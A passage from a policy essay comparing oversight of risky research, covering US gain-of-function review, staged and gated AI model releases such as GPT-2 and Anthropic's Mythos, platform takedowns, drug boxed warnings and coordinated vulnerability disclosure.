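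The low number of proposals examined under the 2017 federal review is hard to interpret. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the panel had examined only three, all from NIH, and that its advice was not binding. Agencies had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen of pandemic potential, but GAO recommended that the health department develop a standard for what that meant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. So the three might have been nearly all the relevant proposals or a small fraction of them. The public still can't easily tell which, because the department does not consistently disclose how many projects involve such pathogens, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

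Critics believe the dangerous work bypassed the panel. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH funded risky coronavirus experiments in Wuhan during the 2014 pause and never sent them for review under the 2017 policy. People have disputed for years whether particular experiments count as gain-of-function research, partly because the term also covers many routine laboratory methods. The critics' complaint about the procedure is still strong, because an agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should examine it.

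### Whether there was less research

When the United States tightened its licensing rules in 2001 and 2002, some scientists feared that researchers would abandon work on dangerous pathogens, including work needed to defend against them. Publications on anthrax and Ebola suggest that this did not happen. After 2002, more papers appeared each year, more researchers wrote them and more organisations collaborated.

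However, each paper cost two to five times as much to produce as before. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen among researchers studying *Klebsiella*, the bacterium used for comparison. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax studies that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, even though those studies posed less risk of theft or escape.

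The rules may not be the only reason for the higher cost per paper. US funding for biodefence research also grew by billions of dollars after 2001, as Rappert notes. New money can attract researchers despite heavier paperwork, which would hide any deterrent effect. It can also raise the cost per paper if it pays for buildings or vaccine development, which produce fewer papers than basic research. The evidence rules out a general collapse in the field, but it can't show how much research would have taken place with the same money and looser rules.

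Scientists may change their plans without any reviewer asking. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six reported changing their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Some dropped projects, and others changed whom they worked with or how they described their work. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. But even if nobody who failed to reply had changed anything, about 2.6% of all those invited would have. That is a far larger share than the one manuscript in thousands that editors flagged, although people and manuscripts aren't directly comparable. Scientists' own caution may have affected more work than formal review did, and it may have stopped some useful projects.

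The clearest recent reduction came in July 2025, when NIH suspended funding for 40 projects under President Trump's order. Britschgi reports that almost none of the projects involved viruses, and that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to suspending low-risk projects on bacteria and fungi. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

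Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who wants much tougher limits, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by leaving their projects off the list. Nobody has published an independent check of what the staff should have reported. If his accusation is even partly right, a compulsory halt can stop safer work while missing its main target, because it too depends on someone reporting the right projects.

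Other scientists think the 2026 policy will deter too much research. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research, according to 虎嗅网. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A commentary on an earlier proposal, *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, argued that extra reviews could slow efforts to track new variants and update vaccines, which are of little use if they come late.

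The government anticipated some of this. The policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and in a declared emergency an agency can request a review that takes no more than 30 days. But a researcher still has to decide months earlier whether to propose a study that might be banned. Someone with two good ideas could reasonably pick the one that needs no review, and no agency would record that the other was dropped. Meanwhile, NIH has paused the 40 or so flagged projects, and it said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that they would remain paused until it had issued its own requirements.

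### Whether the research became safer

Oversight could succeed without reducing research if laboratories did the same experiments with fewer accidents. The licensing rules require trained staff and suitable facilities, and later policies added plans for reducing risk. The best evidence that these measures worked would be a fall in accidents per project, but most evaluations have examined procedures or counted papers.

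The lapses of 2014 are a reason to doubt that the rules worked. The lapses happened at the country's leading public laboratories and involved anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, which the licensing scheme covered. The authorities could use registration to find out who held a pathogen, but it couldn't ensure that scientists killed bacteria before shipping them. Still, laboratories might have had more accidents without the rules, so the lapses don't show that the rules were useless.

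The people who carry out the rules report more trouble understanding them than agreeing with their aims. Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, as institutions prepared for that year's policy (*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, 2025). Participants supported the policy's goals but found its wording unclear, and some said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". They had no extra money for the work and little federal guidance on inspections or risk-reduction plans. They expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. Some also worried that research would move to privately funded laboratories or to countries with weaker oversight.

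The organisers chose participants by invitation, and these were predictions, since the policy had not taken effect. But many of the participants would have had to carry out the policy, and their complaint applies at least as strongly to its replacement. A biosafety officer can check in a minute whether a germ is on a list, but deciding whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences" takes much more judgement, and two careful people might disagree. Since researchers can lose funding for missing a dangerous result, institutions may report almost everything to be safe, which would leave the independent body less time for the projects that matter.

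Status within a university can also affect who follows the rules. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug and others finding that senior scientists often resist safety requirements. An officer who depends on such a scientist's goodwill may find it awkward to enforce them, much as an AI engineer may hesitate to tell a manager that a dataset is unsuitable.

### Whether later use became safer

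In biology, the nearest equivalent of a builder is another laboratory or a company that uses a published result. Overseers also worry about people who want to cause harm, who would ignore any caveat. Most US rules do little about either kind of reader once a result is public.

Licensing is the main exception, because it controls the material rather than relying on goodwill. A person in Harris's position today could not lawfully buy plague bacteria without a registered laboratory and a background check. The protection is incomplete, and Morse notes that scientists have debated whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating many of these pathogens from nature. Licensing is still a serious obstacle, even for a buyer who has never read a warning.

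Authors can also make misuse harder by withholding information. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin for which there was no effective treatment. After consulting several US agencies, they decided, with the journal's agreement, to withhold its genetic sequence until somebody had developed an antitoxin. This is one of the few documented cases in which concern about misuse changed what later readers could do, and the researchers began the process themselves.

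A panel that announces a result is dangerous can also prompt more research, because other scientists may conclude that they need to study the danger. Rappert points out that many disputed experiments led to further work around the world, which researchers justified partly as defence. Some of that work will produce better tests or treatments, but some will create further dangerous results, so the number of follow-up papers would be a poor measure of whether the announcement had made anyone safer.

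The rarity of biological attacks doesn't show whether oversight works. Suppose that without controls, one serious attack would occur every 50 years on average. A country whose rules did nothing would still have about an 82% chance of getting through a given decade without one. Researchers would learn more by tracking more common events, such as suppliers refusing suspicious orders or laboratories losing samples.

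### How AI differs

Biologists usually need outside funding, a suitable laboratory and a supply of the organism, and each gives an outsider a chance to object before the work begins. The Stanford grant review described earlier checks AI research at a similarly early stage, but conference ethics reviewers see only finished work. A company that trains models with its own money needs neither a grant nor a conference's acceptance. A ban on federal funding would hardly affect it, just as US funding policies for biology have mostly not covered private laboratories.

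The 2026 policy is an example of this gap. It doesn't restrict purely computational research, even software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a listed country, institution or person is involved. The ban applies once a federally funded proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent. The White House's science office will instead assemble a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports. Applying the ban only at that stage is reasonable if most of the danger begins in the laboratory, but not if designing the agent is the hard part.

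Copying is also much easier in AI. Repeating an experiment from a virology paper takes practical skill, and Rappert emphasises that much of this skill never appears in print. The most advanced experiments also need costly equipment, so overseers keep some control even after publication. Someone who downloads a model gets a finished product that works as well for a beginner as it did for its makers. When LAION and Runway withdrew their work, other people already had usable copies.

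Before release, though, an AI developer can hold every copy of a model and decide who gets access and on what terms. No laboratory can hold the only supply of plague bacteria, because they also live in wild rodents. Biology's licensing rules are therefore a better guide to controlling a model that its owner still holds than to controlling one that thousands of people have downloaded.

AI may also weaken biology's own safeguards. In mid-2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists signed an open letter about the risk that AI will make it easier to learn how to make biological weapons. They asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA online to screen orders and keep records. If a chatbot can supply some of the skill that papers leave out, withholding a paragraph will protect less than it used to, but a supplier who screens an order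 can still refuse to send the DNA.

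## Limiting who gets access, and on what terms

Authors who worry about how people will use their work can set conditions on access while they still hold every copy. They may release a model in stages over several months, or require people to identify themselves before downloading it. They can also keep the model on their own computers and let customers send it requests over the internet.

| | What the builder must do | What the author can see | What the author can enforce | When control ends |
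|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Wait, or sign an agreement for early access | Public uses of the smaller versions, and partners' results | The date of the next release | When the full model is public, or somebody else releases an equivalent |
| Gated access | Log in, share contact details and accept terms | Who asked, and what they said they would do | Who may download | When the files reach the builder's computer |
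| Hosted service | Open an account and accept the provider's rules | Requests and the model's answers | Which requests the model answers, and who keeps an account | When an answer leaves the service |

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. It therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

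At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced that it would release larger versions one at a time and share the largest with selected partners.

| 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
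| August | 774 million | A report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Most builders had to wait for the larger versions of GPT-2, but four research organisations could study them early, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure connection to the model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) say in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that these agreements took extensive negotiation.

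OpenAI's partners found some reasons for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news articles, and 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in November that a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

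OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text. In August OpenAI had said that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% accurate or better. On a website with a million posts, 1,000 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would catch 950 of the fakes but also wrongly flag 49,950 human posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 999 fakes and wrongly flag 999 human posts.

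Solaiman and colleagues also watched online forums for signs of misuse. They saw discussion of it, mostly among people with little technical skill, but found no evidence that anyone had gone further. They acknowledged that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way.

OpenAI became more willing to release the full model partly because readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. That comparison was fair for the last decision, but comparing each version only with the previous one makes the increase look small. The 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so the score rose by 0.84 points over two steps.

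### How replications limited the delay

The delay could last only until somebody else released an equivalent model. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce its model, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, most of which withheld their versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

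Two master's students at Brown University then released their own version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no experience of language modelling. The students adapted code from a similar project and used about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect generated text.

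Voluntary restraint is fragile because everyone has to agree to it. If five groups can each reproduce a model and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Groups that talk to each other may do better, as Leahy's case suggests. A replication can also be worse than the original, in which case the delay would still have some value. Leahy admitted in an *Addendum* to making "several rookie mistakes" in evaluating the Munich model.

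We can't tell whether the delay prevented any misuse. The smaller versions were public throughout, and OpenAI found no strong evidence that people had misused them. OpenAI's caution seems to have influenced what several other teams published, though they may have had other reasons too. The team behind Grover, a similar model, also released it in stages, Hugging Face kept its own large model private, and AI21 Labs released only a version as big as those already public.

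A staged release can also fail much faster. Stable Diffusion was leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper says that research into a model's social effects generally takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

### Gated downloads

An access restriction lasts longer than a staged release because the author can keep it in place indefinitely. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a review of 14 image datasets of people, recommends restricting access to sensitive data. Creators had already withdrawn 11 of the 14 datasets. In MegaFace, a dataset of faces, 69% of the images had licences that prohibited commercial use, but companies obtained the dataset anyway. The review concludes that a disclaimer alone is unenforceable and that creators should consider each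 access request separately.

On Hugging Face, any author can put a gate on a model. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains the process:

1. The builder logs in and opens the model's page in a browser.
2. The page displays the author's terms and asks the builder to share a username and email address. The author can add questions about the builder's employer, country or intended use.
3. Hugging Face grants access immediately, unless the author has chosen to approve requests by hand.
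4. The author can download a list of everyone who asked, and can block any of them later.

Gating a model fixes one weakness of model cards, because a programmer has to visit the model's page at least once, though they may still click "Agree" without reading anything. Since automatic approval is the default, many gates probably exclude only people who are unwilling to share an email address. Blocking someone later stops further downloads but doesn't remove the files they already have.

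Manual approval excludes people, sometimes for reasons they don't understand. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider its rejection of their request for access to an image model. The user gave a university affiliation, described non-commercial work on robots and asked what further information would help.

### Whether gates change use

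Studies of AI models mostly measure adoption. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history for 851,000 models and recorded the models' features, including any access restrictions. Their data were better than the public download counts because they could count each user at most once a day. These data can show whether fewer people downloaded a model with restricted access, but not whether the people who stayed away were the ones its author was worried about.

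Medical data services provide clearer evidence, because they publish some of their refusals. *Did Not Meet Requirements*, a list from a service that shares drug companies' trial data, includes an academic group's plan to train an AI model. The drug company GSK turned it down because the plan did not meet its requirement that academic groups publish such models and their code for broad non-commercial use. Vivli, a similar platform, lists requests that companies rejected as outside their data-sharing policies, including one to Pfizer about treatments for Crohn's disease.

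These refusals stopped particular people from using particular data. No study has shown that a model card has done the same. The refusals don't show what the applicants did next. Some may have changed their plans, and others may have found different data.

### A paper with tiers of access

In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that the screening systems used by DNA suppliers failed to recognise them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers had spent 10 months working confidentially with suppliers and other organisations to improve the screening, and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the improvements.

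The experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others urged restraint. The team divided its data and code into tiers by hazard. To see the restricted material, researchers must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The scheme has rules for loosening the restrictions if the danger passes.

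This scheme is the best example so far of authors turning a warning in a paper into conditions that later users must meet. It also avoids a problem with many datasets, whose creators eventually move on and stop maintaining them. Microsoft's account doesn't include how many people have applied or how many the committee has accepted, so we can't judge whether the scheme is strict, generous or mostly unused.

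### A hosted model for vetted users

Anthropic chose a hosted service for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and warned of severe consequences for public safety and national security if such abilities spread. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems first.

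By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but repairs were slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations and predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

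Like GPT-2's delay, this one had a time limit, but the people with early access had something specific to do before it ended. Microsoft's protein team had the same advantage, because suppliers could update their screening. Newspaper readers in 2019 had no equivalent way to prepare for machine-written news.

Anthropic has since opened access to a wider range of applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out terms that cover its Mythos models and reduced safeguards on some others:

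1. Applicants prove their identity and describe their security work. Organisations also provide registration details and confirm that they meet security requirements.
2. Anthropic assigns one of three tiers. Individuals can get only the lowest, for defensive work. The company reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.
3. Organisations in the upper tiers may give access to no more than 75 or 25 people, depending on the tier.
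4. Customers normally let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse.
5. A customer who wants to use the model in a product or service for others must apply again for each one. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products whose users can send their own prompts to the model.

The last condition applies directly to builders. OpenAI could only advise people not to deploy CLIP, but Anthropic can remove a customer who builds an unapproved product. Builders who don't want to apply can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas. Anthropic can therefore sell the model widely without offering every customer its most dangerous capabilities. It couldn't do this if people had the model's files.

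Anthropic can close a customer's account, but it can't take back what the customer has already learned from Mythos, such as a flaw in a bank's software. The company publishes how quickly it aims to answer applicants, but not how many it refuses. Its restrictions determined who could use Mythos, but there is no good way to count the attacks they prevented.

Customers can also lose access to a hosted model through no fault of their own. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the company suspended both models for everyone in response. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A builder with a downloaded model would not have lost access to it in this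 way.

### When a platform removes a model

Hosting sites can also restrict a model against its author's wishes. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face dealt with GPT-4chan in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, had trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, used it to post there more than 30,000 times, and then uploaded it to Hugging Face.

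Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive criticised the project but offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added more disclaimers and switched off the features that let people without technical skills try it. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case at the time. Its staff eventually decided that these measures were not enough and blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and this one could have been useful to researchers who study toxic speech.

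Removing models from one site may just move them to another. Civitai, a site for image generation models, once hosted many made to imitate real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 15% of the 221,304 items it surveyed there were labeled as models of a real person. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned such models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users then saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Some stayed available after later removals.

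The ban may still have helped, since a model that is harder to find probably attracts fewer casual users. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer deepfakes afterwards. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), which studied both sites, found Civitai's terms unclear about people's likenesses and suggested that platforms could enforce their rules more consistently. Payment companies, whose services Civitai needed, helped bring about the ban, though they had not made the models or written any warning about them.

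### Who decides, and who can check

The main objection to these restrictions is that they give a few organisations too much power. Several of Anthropic's first partners were already among the world's largest technology companies, and they could start repairing their software months before a small firm could apply. Open release can have the opposite effect. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face before late 2022. Concentration then dropped sharply as online groups and independent developers began building on Stable Diffusion.

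Restrictions also make a developer's claims harder to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to "trust us". Some outside testers had access, including the UK's AI Security Institute. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, but the public could not repeat the test.

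Anthropic later published a ledger of its findings, which allowed some checking. VulnCheck, a security company, could not reconcile the entries with the claim that maintainers had fixed 421 flaws. One list had 70 entries of a certain kind, while another put the number at 82. VulnCheck suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough, though it also called such tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

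Some research requires access to the model itself. The team that reduced Whisper's invented text adjusted patterns inside the model, which it could do because OpenAI had released the model's files. With only a hosted version, the team could have counted the errors but not corrected them this way.

Supporters of restriction reply that developers can give trusted researchers more access than they give the public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. If the developer chooses, auditors may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. IBBIS plays a similar role to the board for the protein data, since applicants don't need Microsoft's approval. Anthropic itself decides who gets Mythos, though the government has a part in the highest tier.

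NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access for biological AI tools, with "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for recognising legitimate users. This would partly answer the objection, particularly if gatekeepers also published their refusals, as the medical data services do. Outsiders could then see whether a developer was turning away its critics or researchers from poorer countries.

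Even fair access criteria take time to apply. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about proposals to restrict data on dangerous pathogens. Anthropic aims to answer applicants within two days for its defensive tier and two weeks for its middle tier, although high demand has slowed middle-tier answers. Two weeks is reasonable for a planned study, but a team dealing with an outbreak or a cyberattack would need an answer much sooner.

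## Warnings backed by legal or professional duties

Access controls come too late for a product that thousands of people already have. Drug regulators face this problem when a side effect emerges years after doctors began prescribing a medicine, and software companies face it when someone finds a flaw in a program already running on people's computers. Like AI researchers, they rely on written warnings. But in both fields a particular person or company has to respond, either because it is their professional duty or because ignoring the warning will harm them. Researchers have also measured these responses, which they have barely done in AI. The European Union has started to impose similar duties on AI developers, but too recently for anyone to have measured the effect.

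### Boxed warnings and the doctor's duty

A boxed warning is the most serious warning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put on a medicine's label. It sits inside a black border at the top of the information for prescribers. According to *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, the FDA introduced these warnings in 1979 for dangers that a doctor must consider before prescribing the drug, such as life-threatening reactions.

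The warning usually doesn't forbid the prescription, and the drug is still the best choice for some patients. But US courts generally hold that a drug company has warned patients adequately if it has warned their doctor, so the doctor becomes responsible for weighing and explaining the risk. A doctor who ignores the warning can face a malpractice claim in which the patient's lawyer uses the label as evidence of carelessness. Even so, the same article reports that many prescribers don't comply, probably because treatments are complicated and patients often have several illnesses or take many drugs.

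### How much prescribing changes

Dusetzina (2011), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, presented a review of 49 studies, published in full the following year. About half the studies dealt with boxed warnings. The results depended on what the FDA had asked doctors to do:

- Requests to monitor patients more closely had no large or lasting effect, and repeating them added little.
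- Advice against prescribing two drugs together worked slowly. In most cases such prescribing fell significantly, but only after more than a year or several warnings.
- Advice against using a drug in certain patients reduced its use in those patients, and in others too.
- General advice to be careful had very different effects from one drug to another.

Doctors changed their prescribing more when the message was specific, when the FDA repeated it and when another drug was available. The review also found that doctors and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. Many may have learned only that a drug was dangerous, which would explain why its use also fell among patients the FDA had not mentioned.

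British evidence gives a better idea of how large these effects are. In *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020) collected 40 studies of 25 warnings and re-analysed those with enough data. They projected the trend before each warning 12 months ahead and compared it with what doctors prescribed. For example, if the trend predicted 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors wrote 660, the change was −34%.

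| What the UK regulator did | Average change in prescribing after 12 months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the drug | −78% | −60% to −96% |
| Restricted or changed its approved uses | −34% | −12% to −55% |
| Asked doctors to "be aware" of a risk, without recommending any action | −11% | −8% to −15% |

A "be aware" message is the closest of the three to a typical caveat in an AI paper, and it had by far the smallest effect. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* also suggests that clear instructions help. It compared warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia, and found much stronger evidence that the 2004 warning had worked. The researchers thought this fitted the differences in how the regulator had designed and sent the warnings. They also noted earlier evidence that warnings work better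 when they tell prescribers what to do.

Addressing the warning to a named person may matter as well. Prescribing fell by 47% on average after the regulator wrote directly to health professionals, compared with 13% after it put the warning in a general news bulletin. Regulators presumably send letters about the worst dangers, which would explain part of the gap. When Weatherburn and colleagues compared only warnings that restricted or changed a drug's uses, the falls were 42% and 17%, with wide, overlapping margins of error. A more recent review, *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes* (De Vries, Denig and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable to direct letters.

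The British averages are probably too high for an ordinary warning. Weatherburn and colleagues could only use published studies, and researchers are more likely to study a warning that drew attention. They also rated most of the studies as at high risk of bias, because doctors had often heard about the danger from journals before the regulator acted. In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) found a modest average effect across warnings from four countries. AusDoc's *Why doctors may pay scant attention to medicine safety warnings* reports that the effect was a 6% reduction in prescribing and that the researchers blamed vague wording. Some doctors also doubted that regulators were independent, and the warnings did not fit well into their daily work.

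Even professionals who could lose their licence may change very little after reading a warning from a national regulator, so an anonymous programmer who reads a paragraph by three graduate students is unlikely to change more, on average.

### New patients and existing ones

The average of 6% includes some large effects and some failures. In the United States, use of the antibiotic azithromycin fell by 14.3% after the FDA warned of dangerous heart rhythms, according to the University of Sydney (2022). *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) lists other examples. Prescriptions fell after boxed warnings on a common group of antidepressants, but not measurably after one on bupropion, another antidepressant. For the fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, a warning about nerve damage reduced prescribing, but a later one about tears in the main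 artery did not.

Shanmugam and colleagues studied montelukast, an asthma drug that received a boxed warning in March 2020 because of possible effects on mood and behaviour. They used insurance records for about 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who weren't taking montelukast started it each month. Afterwards, that rate fell by 1.7 per 1,000, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. But the share of patients taking the drug declined by only about 5% in two years, because most of those already taking it continued.

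COVID-19 disrupted medical care in the same month, but the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation because use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising. Continuing to take montelukast may also have been sensible. Years of taking a drug without trouble give a patient evidence about their own risk that the warning doesn't cover, and many people take montelukast because other treatments have failed.

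Builders probably also find a warning easier to heed before they have built anything. A team choosing its first image model can respond to a caveat by picking a different model, whereas a team with a finished product would have to rebuild and retest it. Caveats added months or years after a release, like the disclaimer added to Labeled Faces in the Wild 12 years later, reach many people who have already built something.

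Fluoroquinolones also show how easily a warning can get credit for a change that was already happening. Sankar, Swanson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings*, analysed 2.7 million visits by US patients with sinusitis, bronchitis or simple urinary infections. Prescribing of these antibiotics was already falling by 0.18 percentage points a month before the FDA's 2013 warning. Doctors prescribed them in 7.4% of cases between that warning and the next one in 2016, and in 5.4% afterwards. The researchers attribute an immediate drop of only 0.77 points to the 2016 warning, and the monthly decline slowed after each of the two. Anyone who claims that a model card reduced misuse would need to rule out that misuse was already falling.

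### When heeding a warning does harm

People who give up a product usually replace it with another. Weatherburn and colleagues found that prescriptions of substitutes rose by 28% on average after British drug warnings. In the few studies that tracked patients' health, the harms that regulators wanted to prevent fell by 10%, but unintended harms rose by 7%.

More detail doesn't always make a warning's effects more targeted. Australian and British regulators warned that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer and named the patients most at risk. In *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues found that use fell substantially in both countries, but no more among the patients at risk than among others. Presumably, some patients who could have benefited from the drug stopped getting it.

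Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, is a worse case. After the FDA warned of psychiatric side effects, use of the drug fell by 38% in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* suggests that the decline in use among military veterans may have damaged public health, because smoking is so deadly. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase in those side effects.

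Antidepressants for young people have caused the longest dispute. In trials involving more than 4,400 children and adolescents, about 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA issued an advisory in 2003, added a boxed warning that took effect in 2005, and extended that warning to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely, not to stop treating them.

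Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed 34 studies of what followed the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no increase. Several found fewer visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and less treatment. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicide deaths then rose markedly. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Soumerai concluded the warnings may now do "more harms than benefits".

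The evidence that treatment declined is stronger than the evidence that the decline caused deaths. Suicide rates change for many reasons, and no country randomized which doctors received the warning. When some of the same researchers made a similar argument in the *BMJ* in 2014, critics objected that poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts, since they include accidents and miss attempts by other means. Soumerai and colleagues also urge caution about the monitoring result, because it comes from a single study. Still, if they are even partly right, the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely and doctors treated fewer patients instead, even though they take FDA warnings seriously.

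The equivalent risk in AI is that a builder abandons a model whose card discloses its faults for one that has worse faults but whose card lists none. This could happen often, since few model cards mention limitations, and it would put the authors who tested their work most carefully at a disadvantage.

### Telling the software maker first

Security researchers have developed a different kind of warning, which they address to the one organisation that can remove the hazard. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes later. A typical case goes like this:

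1. The finder sends the maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. They agree on a publication date, or the finder sets one. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, normally allows 90 days.
3. The maker writes a patch and releases it.
4. The finder publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

A coordinator can help when whoever finds a flaw can't reach the product's maker, or when several companies' products share the flaw. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University.

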